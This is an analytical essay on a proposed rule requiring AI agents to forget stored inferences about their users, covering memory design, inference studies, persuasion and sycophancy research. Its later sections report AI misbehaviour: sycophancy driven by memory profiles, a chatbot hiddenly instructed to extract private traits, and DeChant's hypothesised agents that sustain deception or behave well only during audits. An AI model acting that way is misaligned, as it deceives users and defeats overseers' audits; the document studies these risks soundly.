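# Mandatory forgetting of inferences as a safety constraint on AI agents

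## The proposal and how an agent remembers its user

Mandatory forgetting of inferences is a candidate safety rule for AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out tasks with tools (email, a calendar, a browser) over many steps, and many agents remember their user from one session to the next. Such an agent keeps what the user told it. It also keeps conclusions of its own, for instance that the user earns well, or has a short temper, or may be ill. The rule concerns only these conclusions, and it runs as follows:

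> The operator of an AI agent must delete every conclusion that the agent drew about its user and that the user did not state. The operator must do this within a fixed time of a specified starting point, whether or not the records behind the conclusion are kept.

Such a conclusion is an *inference*, and the deadline for deleting it is a *retention limit*. *Raw records* are the messages, files, emails and logs that the system receives from the user or a tool and stores unchanged.

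Suppose a woman uses an agent for everyday errands. In early March she asks it what settles nausea in the mornings. A week later she asks which dose of folic acid to buy, and near the end of the month she has it look up how much maternity leave her employer offers. She never says she is pregnant. On 28 March the agent adds a line to its memory: "probably pregnant". With a 30-day limit that starts on the day of writing, the operator must delete the line by 27 April, even if the three questions stay in her chat history for years. (She may not be pregnant at all. She may have a pregnant sister. The line would last just as long.)

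The proposal differs from three more familiar measures. Deletion on request works only if the user knows about a stored inference and cares enough to ask, whereas a retention limit also applies to inferences she has never seen. Deleting chat logs is close to the reverse of the proposal, since it removes her three questions but can leave "probably pregnant" in the agent's memory. The third measure is a ban on making the inference at all. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) separates control over inferences into the stages of generation, retention and transmission to others. In that scheme, a ban acts at generation and a time limit acts at retention. Under the time limit, the agent may use its guess for 30 days, for example to leave unpasteurised cheese off a shopping list.

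A ban would also be hard to define, because agents draw such conclusions during ordinary work. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives two examples. A user who declines an agent's suggestion to go for a run gives it some evidence about their physical state, and a user who keeps asking an agent to read messages aloud gives it evidence about their eyesight. Neither user has shared any sensitive data. A time limit lets agents draw these conclusions and restricts only how long they may keep them.

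### Where information about a user can sit

The *context window* is the text that a model receives when it produces a response: its instructions, the recent conversation and anything else the software has fetched. Its capacity is limited and its contents are temporary, so the software must store anything the agent will need in a later session and load it back into the window then.

Raw records are the plainest form of storage. In the example they are the three questions, word for word, with their dates.

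*Derived memory* is anything the system itself wrote from other records, such as a summary, an extracted fact or a profile entry. Much of it only restates those records, as in "Asked about folic acid, 10 March", but some of it contains an inference, such as "probably pregnant". Monteiro and colleagues describe this as two hops, one from messages to stated facts and another from those facts to attributes that the user never mentioned. Their example is a woman who asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave, from which a model can guess her role at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health. Saved copies of the model's intermediate reasoning are also derived memory, though people easily overlook them. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), lists reasoning traces and partial plans among the material that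 agents turn into memory.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Agents search their memory by comparing embeddings, so a question about buying a pram can bring up "probably pregnant" even though the two share no words. The numbers look meaningless to a reader, but *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) counts embeddings as derived data on the grounds that an attacker can recover much of the text from them.

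An agent can also hold information about its user in the *model weights*, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Information about a particular user gets into the weights only if someone trains the model on that user's data. Researchers do build such agents, and *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) studies them. One of its requirements is that the agent should decline to answer from a fact that is no longer valid. Weights have no row or file that corresponds to "probably pregnant", so that inference can't be deleted the way a stored record can.

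(Hu and colleagues sort agent memory slightly differently, into text-like units, weights and "latent" memory, meaning internal numerical states that a system carries forward. For a retention limit, latent memory raises much the same difficulty as embeddings: it is something the system computed from the user's words, in a form that nobody can read.)

### How memories come to be written from memories

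Ameur and colleagues describe the loop that memory software for agents usually follows, using the open-source package mem0 as their example. When new messages arrive, the software searches for related memories by embedding and places them in the context window with the new messages and a few recent ones. The model reads all of this and writes new memories, which may be extracted facts, corrections to older facts or a summary of the session. The software then embeds and indexes these memories so that later searches can bring them back into the context window.

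Hu and colleagues put the loop into symbols. Let $M_t$ be the memory at step $t$, $\phi_t$ the material that the agent has just produced or received, $o_t$ what it currently observes, and $Q$ its task. Then

$$M^{\text{form}}_{t+1} = F(M_t, \phi_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = E(M^{\text{form}}_{t+1}), \qquad m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q).$$

Here $F$ selects candidates for memory. $E$ adds them to the existing store and may merge duplicates, resolve conflicts and discard items that seem of little use. $R$ retrieves $m_t$, the memories given to the model. The agent acts on $m_t$, and its actions help produce the next $\phi_t$, so old memories influence new ones. A retention limit would be another operation inside $E$, except that no estimate of an item's usefulness could override it.

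The design appeared in *Generative Agents* (2023), which reported on a simulated town where a language model ran each inhabitant. Each inhabitant had a "memory stream" of dated observations in plain English. When the total importance of an inhabitant's recent events passed a threshold, which happened two or three times a simulated day, the software showed the model the 100 latest records and asked for the three most salient questions that could be answered from them. It then retrieved memories relevant to each question and asked the model for insights, with the numbers of the records that supported them. From entries about a man reading and talking about gentrification, the model produced the statement that he was dedicated to his research on the subject. These statements, called reflections, were added to the same stream as the observations, so later reflections could build on earlier ones.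 The result is a tree with observations as its leaves and more abstract claims about the person further up.

That system also had a kind of fading, but it fell short of forgetting in the proposal's sense because it never deleted a memory. The software ranked memories for retrieval by the sum of three scores, for relevance, importance and recency. The recency score was multiplied by 0.995 for each simulated hour since the last retrieval, so a memory that went unused for a week kept about 43 per cent of that score. A low score only moved a memory down the ranking, and each retrieval restored the recency score in full, so a guess that kept proving relevant would have kept a high recency score indefinitely.

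In the pregnancy example, the woman asks for holiday ideas on 15 April. The search returns "probably pregnant", the model suggests short flights, and at the end of the session it writes "prefers short-haul travel this summer, expecting a baby", dropping the "probably". On 27 April the operator deletes the line from March. The holiday line is twelve days old and has eighteen days left if its own retention period began when the agent wrote it. By then its content may also be in a profile entry with an even later date. The same mechanism can entrench a mistake. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), treats self-reinforcing error as the central risk of memory that agents write by reflecting, since one wrong reflection in a long-running agent can affect thousands of later decisions.

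The share of an agent's memory that arises this way depends on the software, but it is not small. When Ameur and colleagues ran a language model over a set of long test conversations, it wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of dialogue. They had planted 35 secrets in the conversations, and in 14 cases a small model copied the exact secret into a derived memory. Deleting the original messages would have left those copies in place. Commercial assistants also rewrite memory in the background. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT changes a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore into a note about a past one.

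### What "forgetting" might mean

For the line "probably pregnant", the word could refer to any of the following.

- *The record is gone.* The operator has erased the line and its copies, including later entries that repeat it, their embeddings and the backups.
- *The conclusion is out of reach.* Nobody, the agent included, can work out from the surviving records that she is probably pregnant.
- *The influence is gone.* The model behaves as if it had never had the information, which becomes a separate problem once someone has trained it on her conversations.

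As worded, the rule requires only that the agent delete the record. Whether this achieves much depends on the other two. In the example, the questions about nausea, folic acid and maternity leave all remain, so the agent could infer the pregnancy again.

### Where the idea comes from, and whether anyone has adopted it

The idea that digital information should expire goes back to Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a scholar of internet regulation. His *Useful Void* (2007) argued that societies had forgotten by default for millennia, that cheap storage had reversed this, and that a simple rule combining law and technology could restore the old default. Two years later, in *Delete*, he made the proposal for which he became known, expiration dates for information. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Should Information Have an Expiration Date?* quotes his account of how they would work: when saving a file,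 the user enters a date alongside the name and location, and the system deletes the file on that date. The user can change the date at any time. In an interview with Deutsche Welle, *Expiration date* (2010), he estimated that the scheme would solve 70 or 80 per cent of the problem, and he put less weight on the deletion than on making people consider how long something will matter. A review of *Delete* for records managers saw less novelty in the idea, remarking that retention schedules were already in use.

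His expiry dates would need changing to work for inferences, because people are prompted to set them when they save something. An agent writes an inference such as "probably pregnant" unasked, and the user may never learn of it, so she has no chance to choose a date. This is presumably why a rule for inferences would have to fix the period in advance. In the interview, he came closest to covering inferences when he said he wanted to be able to tell Amazon to use a book purchase for recommendations for two months and no longer. Even there, the date applies to the purchase, which is a raw record, and the guess about his tastes lapses as a consequence.

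Later writers applied the idea to AI. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, cite Mayer-Schönberger and call for "forgetting-by-design", arguing that a partner who remembers everything holds power over one who forgets. Their time limits apply to episodes, though. They suggest that a firm delete or aggregate purchases and chats older than some number of months, and that a system could compress old interactions into abstract summaries while the details fade. In the example, this could remove the three questions but keep the conclusion. The privacy-aware scheme in *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) also allows summaries to replace clusters of old episodes, and a storage budget rather than a date triggers its deletions.

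Nobody appears to have proposed or enacted the rule in exactly the form given above, but several people have come close. In *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, Frazier and Joseph (2025) describe agent memories as "discrete inferences" about the user. They mention a "rolling expiration date" as one option but do not recommend it, and they warn that it may delete context the user later needs. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* lists periodic expiration among the necessary but underdeveloped checks on reflections. It does so for the sake of accuracy and does not specify a period. A participant interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, preferred that the companion not retain a passing mood at all, and added that "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough".

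Among laws, the closest match is a regulation in Colorado on "sensitive data inferences". It requires permanent deletion within 24 hours of collection or of the end of processing, whichever comes first, but only as one of the conditions under which a company may skip asking for consent. A company that obtains consent is outside the 24-hour condition. In California, a bill on children's chatbots, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyses as it stood in June 2026, would by default have operators delete a child's conversation history, interaction logs and personal input within 48 hours. The definition does not mention inferences. (General data protection law also limits how long companies may store personal data, without fixing a period for conclusions in particular.)

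The best working precedent is Topics, an advertising feature in Google's Chrome browser that derived a handful of interests each week from the user's browsing history, such as "Fitness" or "Travel & Transportation". According to Google's *Get to know the new Topics API for Privacy Sandbox*, the browser kept each topic for three weeks and then deleted it without the user having to ask. This put an automatic deadline on inferences, but they came from a curated list of harmless interests, whereas an agent's notes are open-ended. The deadline also didn't stop Chrome from inferring the same topic again. MSPoweruser's *Here's how to stop Google Chrome showing ads* told readers that a topic Chrome had deleted might reappear as they kept browsing. Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, announced that Google would retire Topics and several related features, citing low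 adoption.

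## What counts as an inference about a user

To apply the rule, an operator must be able to distinguish the agent's inferences from everything else the system holds about the user. The pregnancy example contains four kinds of information.

| Sort | In the example | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | She asks which dose of folic acid to buy | Stays |
| Observed | A log shows that she opened her employer's leave policy at one in the morning | Stays |
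| Concluded and stored | The agent writes "probably pregnant" | Must go by the deadline |
| Momentary | While answering a question about dinner, the model leans towards dishes that are safe in pregnancy, and writes nothing down about her | Leaves no record to delete |

Information an agent observes about a user counts as a raw record, even if the user never stated it. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of commercial agents, distinguishes visible memory, which users can open, from internal memory, which may stay hidden from them. The forgetting rule covers conclusions stored in either.

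As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which it uses to produce the next word. These numbers can encode a guess about the user. Such an inference is momentary because the software normally discards the activations when the reply ends.

### Where the lines blur

Real memory entries often fall between what a user said and what the system concluded. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved about 65 people, who had explicitly asked it to remember something in only 4 per cent of cases. GPT-4o rated how far each entry followed from the user's own history, and classed 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. About 23 per cent therefore went beyond what the person had written, though the true share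 may be lower because GPT-4o did not see files that users had uploaded.

The borderline entries are mostly mundane. One person asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT saved that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. Another wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". He probably does, but he could have been buying a present for someone who does.

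Some software mixes stated facts and inferences by design. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, a 2026 study, includes an instruction for extracting user attributes from conversations. The output is one exhaustive list of stable, general traits rather than one-time statements, with a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each. An operator who later wants to delete only the inferences can't identify them by score, because the top band, 0.9 to 1.0, covers attributes that are "explicitly stated or very clear".

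An inference is harder to recognise when it is stored only as a score. Monteiro and colleagues built a research tool that turned a request for help with a sick-leave note into the inference "May feel work pressure while sick", with a confidence of 78 per cent. If a system stored only "burnout risk: 0.78", the entry would look like a measurement, but it would still be an inference about the user.

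Plans are harder to classify. Suppose the agent's to-do list contains "pasteurised cheese only" and "no long flights after August". Neither item describes the user. *InferPriv* (2026), which tests what an assistant's outgoing messages reveal, separates requests from private attributes. It has a second model read only the message and make up to three guesses at the private attribute, and warns it that a request for a particular meal is not itself a private attribute. That separation suits a test of leakage, but a forgetting rule must also cover plans that make sense only if the user is pregnant, because they preserve the conclusion after the operator has deleted "probably pregnant".

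A workable test is to treat an entry as stated only if the system can point to where the user said it, and as an inference otherwise. An inferred entry such as "User likes Nirvana" would then be forgotten along with an inferred pregnancy. Losing the music preference unnecessarily would make playlists worse, which seems tolerable.

### How well models infer traits from ordinary text

The modern evidence starts with *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). They collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status. Of the nine language models given the comments, the best got about 85 per cent of the attributes right at the first guess and 95 per cent within three guesses, at a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. GPT-4 placed one commenter in Melbourne from a complaint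 about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used mostly there. Commercial anonymisation tools failed to prevent many of these inferences.

Researchers inferred the labels in that experiment by reading the profiles, so the 85 per cent applies to traits that a careful human could also find. It is weaker evidence about people whose comments revealed nothing personal. The experiment also used Reddit comments rather than conversations with an assistant.

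Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, dealt with both problems. They obtained complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their own age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users stated any of these outright, then had an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, guess them from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of guesses that are correct with the share of a group's members that the model finds.

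| Trait | Model | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Some of these inferences were easy, since writing in Portuguese reveals that a participant is Brazilian. The data also included search and viewing records for 212 of the Indian participants, which are observed data of the kind an agent with a browser would see. YouTube searches revealed religion better than chats did (0.83 against 0.71), while chats revealed education better than any of the search or viewing records did.

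*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) reports a less alarming result. The researchers showed Kimi K2.6, a much stronger open model, 7,481 real conversations one at a time, with its thinking mode off, and asked it to infer seven traits of each user. The model did better than always guessing the largest group on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. On education it scored 33 out of 100, while always guessing the largest group would have scored about 60.

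The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Zaman and Garimella's model read months of someone's messages, while Kimi saw a single chat, often one in which the participant had been told to discuss values or a controversy. An agent with a long memory is closer to the first case. (The discussion of time limits returns to how accuracy grows with the amount of data.) Single chats can still be very revealing when the subject is personal. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that, in its most extreme case, a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from one conversation.

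Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences drawn from their own histories, and the users rated 77 per cent of 215 inferences as accurate. Participants chose half of these because they stood out, and the tool chose the rest for their sensitivity, so I would not read the figure as a general accuracy rate. It does suggest that plausible profiles are easy to produce.

### The model's picture of its user while it answers

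None of these experiments shows that a model forms such guesses when nobody asks. For that, researchers look at activations. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a trait from a model's internal numbers. If $x$ is the list of activations at some layer, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(\langle x, \theta\rangle),$$

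where $\theta$ is a list of learned weights, $\langle x,\theta\rangle$ is the weighted sum and $\sigma$ squeezes it into a probability. They trained the probes on conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or social status. On held-out conversations the probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

The researchers then shifted the model's activations toward a particular user trait while it was answering. Without this change, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii. When they set its internal representation of the user to low social status, it said that no direct flights existed.

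Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) has since weakened the evidence from the reading half of this work. A classifier trained only on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations did almost as well as the probes, scoring 98 per cent for age, 92 for gender, 97 for education and 96 for social status. The role-played users had made their traits obvious, so a high probe score could not establish that the model had a picture of them, though Garg points out that this does not show it had none. The steering result still stands, but it shows that a model responds to such a picture when someone installs it, not that the model forms one unprompted. On real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that probes for users' true traits performed only modestly.

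Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, changed the target. They looked for what the model takes the user to be, right or wrong, measured by its answers to multiple-choice questions about the user after reading a natural chat. Their method compresses the activations $h$ from that chat into a short list of 128 numbers, $v = Ah$. It then adds these to the activations $h'$ of a second copy of the model that has not seen the chat:

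$$\tilde{h} = h' + Bv.$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$ until the second copy answers the questions as the first one did. The second copy never receives the conversation, so any information it has about the user must have come through $v$.

Editing $v$ changed the answer about the chosen trait in 78 per cent of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, against 13 per cent for a random edit of the same size. The edits also changed answers about other traits 37 per cent of the time, so they weren't specific to the chosen trait, but they did affect open-ended output such as film recommendations. Across three models, only about a fifth of the representation was specific to the person. The average user was represented as male, European, middle-income and apolitical, mostly with low confidence. This helps to reconcile the results, because a model's representation of its user can affect its answers and still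 often be wrong about her.

Stronger models show signs of the same thing. Agent software such as Claude Code places the user's email address in the context window. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user appears to be a particular AI researcher. The effect varies by model and by person. Holmov and colleagues, describing that work, say the models rarely mention that they have recognised anyone.

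A retention limit is a poor fit for an inference of this sort, which may exist for a few seconds, influence a reply and disappear, leaving the operator nothing to delete thirty days later. The limit starts to matter once the guess is stored. *DAIQ* (2025), a study of demographic guesses from users' questions, warns that systems logging such guesses can build profiles that users cannot inspect or correct. The log may simply be the chat history. If the agent once replied "since you're expecting, avoid the brie", that reply contains the inference, and deleting the memory entry does not remove it from the transcript.

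### Four hard cases

The rule has to cover wrong inferences too. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study had pasted in a job description, and the tool mistook a detail of the job for a fact about the participant. It treated another participant's single request as a lasting habit. Zaman and Garimella's model classified 165 of 360 women as men, often because they had asked about technical subjects. An exemption for wrong inferences would protect only the people the system judges correctly. It would also require the operator to check whether each inference was true, which means collecting more information about the user.

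"People who ask about folic acid are often pregnant" is general knowledge, and no sensible rule would make an agent forget it. But once the software puts a woman who asks about folic acid in a segment called "expectant parents", it has drawn a conclusion about her, however many others share the label. The default user that Holmov and colleagues found is a different case. The model applies that assumption to everyone before anyone has typed a word, so it isn't drawn from her data, and deleting her records would not remove it.

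An agent may infer something about someone other than the user, such as that the user's sister is probably pregnant. As worded, the rule covers only conclusions about the user, so the agent could keep this one for years. The sister may never have used the agent, and she is even less likely than the user to find the stored inference. A rule meant to limit what agents know about people would have to cover conclusions about any person. This broader wording also matters for the user, because a guess that her mother and sister share a hereditary illness is indirectly a guess about her too.

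*The user later confirms it.* On 10 April she writes, "I'm due in October." She has now stated the pregnancy herself, so the rule does not cover her message or a faithful note of it. The agent's entry from March should still expire on 27 April, along with anything the agent added that she did not confirm, such as a guess that she is anxious about money. Otherwise an operator could keep its inferences by getting users to agree to them. Staab and colleagues simulated a similar tactic, in which a chatbot had a hidden instruction to steer the conversation towards harmless-looking questions whose answers reveal private traits. Confirmation therefore has to require that she say it herself. Accepting a shopping list without brie does not count, and neither does failing to delete an entry she may never have seen.

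## The case for forgetting as a safety measure, and its costs

The case for a retention limit on inferences rests on five claims:

1. Agents accumulate inferences about their users.
2. These inferences give whoever holds them power to persuade, manipulate, discriminate against or expose the user.
3. That power grows the longer the operator keeps the inferences.
4. Deleting the inferences reduces it.
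5. The reduction is worth its cost.

Whether deletion works is a technical question. The other claims concern the harm that inferences can do and the benefits that forgetting would sacrifice.

Accumulation is the easiest of these to establish, since nearly a quarter of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues examined went beyond anything the person had written. Deleting all such entries would remove the few about pregnancy or debt, but a sceptic could call this far too blunt because most are harmless, like a note that a user likes Nirvana. A narrower rule, however, would need a person or model to pick out the dangerous entries, and entries that seem harmless alone can be revealing in combination. "No wine", "no sushi" and "tired lately" would probably each pass as harmless, though together they could suggest that the user is pregnant.

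### Persuasion

An agent that knows its user's worries might use them to change her mind or to sell her something. The figure that seems to support this fear best comes from Salvi and colleagues (2025). *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives it as an 81.2 per cent rise in the odds of persuasion compared with a persuader that had no personal data, but that appears to be a misreading. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the finding as GPT-4, equipped with demographic data, outperforming human debaters. A comparison with humans can't separate the effect of the personal data from what GPT-4 would have achieved without it.

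Experiments that isolate the effect of personal data on persuasion have mostly found it to be small. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models try to shift the opinions of 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. They gave some models the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included nine demographic and political facts about each participant. Personalisation increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and no version increased it by more than one point. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence increased the shift by about 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

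Later work also suggests that information is the source of AI's persuasive power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

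Outside politics, the results on personalised persuasion are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), charity appeals tailored to the reader's demographic group raised more than generic appeals in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong group raised less than generic ones in both, so a mistaken inference can make persuasion less effective. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that 55.5 per cent of participants picked a sponsored product even though the researchers had labelled such products and warned that the chatbot would promote them. A chatbot can therefore sell effectively even without a profile of the customer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the research on personalised persuasion conflicting, which seems right.

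A profile may matter more for choosing what to offer someone than for winning an argument with them. Knowing that a woman is probably pregnant would hardly help an agent argue with her about immigration, but a shop could use it to decide what to advertise to her and when. Dorri and Zwick cite the case of Target, an American retailer that predicted its customers' pregnancies. The political experiments did not measure that kind of targeting, and their profiles contained much less information than an agent could gather over months of running someone's errands.

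A randomised trial at Google DeepMind comes closer to everyday use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and neither for the control group. Repeated use changed people more than personalisation did, and personalisation made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they said they had disclosed, or how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted.

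Some results hinted at the other direction. People whose chatbot remembered them accepted more of its plausible suggestions, and the number of personal details in their messages rose faster from day to day. Both effects were small (0.17 and 0.08 standard deviations) and came from exploratory analyses without correction for multiple tests. The chatbot was also not set up to exploit anyone, and the study lasted only five days, while an agent might run for years.

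### Agreement with the user

The evidence that memory changes what a model does is stronger for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when the model should correct them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students, about 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten stories of personal conflict, adapted from posts by people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the narrator had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations.

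| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the five models, derived memory did far more damage than the raw records behind it, which is consistent with the case for the forgetting rule. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information. A separate test in the same study bears more directly on inferences. When two of the models explained political topics, their explanations moved towards the student's own views only where the model could infer those views correctly from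 the conversations.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used better controls. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented user, and counted only agreement that the facts did not warrant. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised unwarranted agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long technical conversation lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so extra text alone does not explain the increase.

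Their design also gives a rough idea of what deleting a profile could achieve while the chat history remains. A profile followed by a long conversation with the same invented user raised unwarranted agreement by 3.53 points, of which the profile accounted for 1.82. Deleting only the profile would therefore leave an increase of about 1.7 points, nearly half.

The most alarming failure rates come from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models. The median model failed 97 per cent of the sycophancy cases and 53 per cent of the cases in which a memory from one part of life could intrude on an unrelated question. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the cases came from an automated search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and a case counted as a failure if any one of three attempts went wrong. The paper also found that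 sycophancy fell substantially when memory was switched off.

Developers can apparently train away much of this problem without deleting anything. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, the profile added 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus, and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in Jain and colleagues' study.

### From memory to action

All of these experiments measured replies, but an agent also acts. Frazier and Joseph imagine an agent that has noticed its user usually goes to the pub after a day with more than three hours of meetings. Whenever the calendar looks full, the agent acts on this outdated guess and reserves a table, although the user is now trying to drink less.

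*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) gives the fullest argument for treating memory as a safety problem in its own right. Chad DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, is concerned with *episodic memory*, an agent's memory of particular events it took part in. He describes four risks. An agent could sustain a long deception, which requires remembering what it has done and told people. It could retain, and pass on, things its user would prefer it to forget. It could learn when safety audits tend to happen and behave well only then. It could also reuse old episodes in ways nobody foresaw. His example of this last risk is a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour and later walks into the neighbour's flat to fetch some, because it didn't grasp that the owner had asked permission.

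These are arguments rather than findings. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure in a simulation, deceived about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning, but a scratchpad for one task only roughly approximates memory that lasts months. Pulipaka and colleagues left the study of agents that use tools to future work. Stored inferences can very plausibly steer later actions, because agents load memories into the context window, but this work has not measured how often they do so harmfully.

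DeChant proposes four principles for building such memory:

- People should be able to interpret the memories.
- Users should be able to add and delete them.
- Their format should allow users to detach them from the rest of the system.
- The agent should not be able to edit them.

The ban on editing means an operator would need separate software to enforce a retention limit, since an agent that can erase its own notes can also erase the evidence of its mistakes. The forgetting rule would also leave most of the risks that worry DeChant in place, because they extend well beyond inferences about the user. For example, an agent that had forgotten its inference that a user was "probably pregnant" could still remember every audit it had undergone.

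### When only one side forgets

Dorri and Zwick give a different reason for forgetting, which they call *memory power asymmetry*. It arises when one party can record, retain, retrieve and combine a shared history far better than the other. In one of their examples, a customer disputes a refused loan and the provider quotes from archived conversations, while the customer has no comparable record. The imbalance can affect users even if the company never abuses it, because a user who expects an agent to remember everything may start to censor herself.

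Their paper also gives a reason to think the power grows with time. Each interaction adds detail to a picture of the user's fears, temptations and money troubles, a process they call vulnerability accumulation. They present no data for this theory, and they expect a moderate amount of AI memory to improve people's well-being and only a large amount to reduce it.

The asymmetry has two weaknesses as an argument for deleting inferences in particular. First, it concerns *shared* history, and "probably pregnant" was never shared. The woman can't forget a line she never knew about, and showing it to her would reduce the imbalance more than deleting it after 30 days. Second, the comparison with human forgetting counts against deleting inferences. According to Dorri and Zwick, people lose much of an everyday conversation within days or weeks, while their general knowledge is more stable. A friend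 might forget the question about folic acid but remember the pregnancy, whereas the rule would have the agent do the reverse.

How long an agent keeps a memory most clearly affects the risk of exposure. Frazier and Joseph point out that the longer memories last, the more likely someone is to misuse them, subpoena them or steal them in a breach. Each email the agent writes in the meantime is another chance for it to reveal the stored line.

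The link with time is much looser for persuasion, because inferences go stale and influence can outlast the inference that made it possible. An agent that has changed its user's mind on day 5 no longer needs the inference on day 31. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect on opinions remained a month later, and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that persisted for 14 days.

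### What forgetting costs

Frazier and Joseph tell a cautionary story about a user who asks an agent to forget a peanut allergy. Months later, the user has forgotten the request and has the agent order lunch. It arrives with peanut sauce, and the user ends up in the hospital. A retention limit on inferences would not affect the record of an allergy the user had stated, but it would delete the record of one the agent had inferred, say from two returned satay dishes and a question about safe restaurants. The user would then face the same risk without having chosen to delete anything.

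The agent could ask the user to confirm an inference before the deadline for forgetting it. "Are you allergic to peanuts?" is a reasonable question, and a yes turns the inference into a stated fact. "Are you pregnant?" is a much worse question to get from software, especially when a colleague can see the screen. An agent that forgets its inferences every month might repeat the question each time.

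Patterns that develop over months are harder to protect. Suppose an agent notes in January that its user has stopped mentioning friends, in March that he is sleeping badly, and in May that he is giving away his possessions. If each note is deleted after 30 days, the agent never has two of them at once. The user's messages remain, so a model could still detect the pattern, but only if something triggered the software to retrieve the right messages together.

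Existing experiments give some sense of the losses, although none tests this rule. *Forgetful but Faithful* argues that deletion by age alone discards items that are old but still useful. Across its 300 simulation runs, a policy that combined age with importance and summaries scored best overall. In *FSFM*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested selective forgetting on records from a China Mobile customer-service assistant. Their system removed all the hazardous content and kept more than 70 per cent of the high-value content. A fixed deadline could lose more because, unlike their system, it doesn't take usefulness into account.

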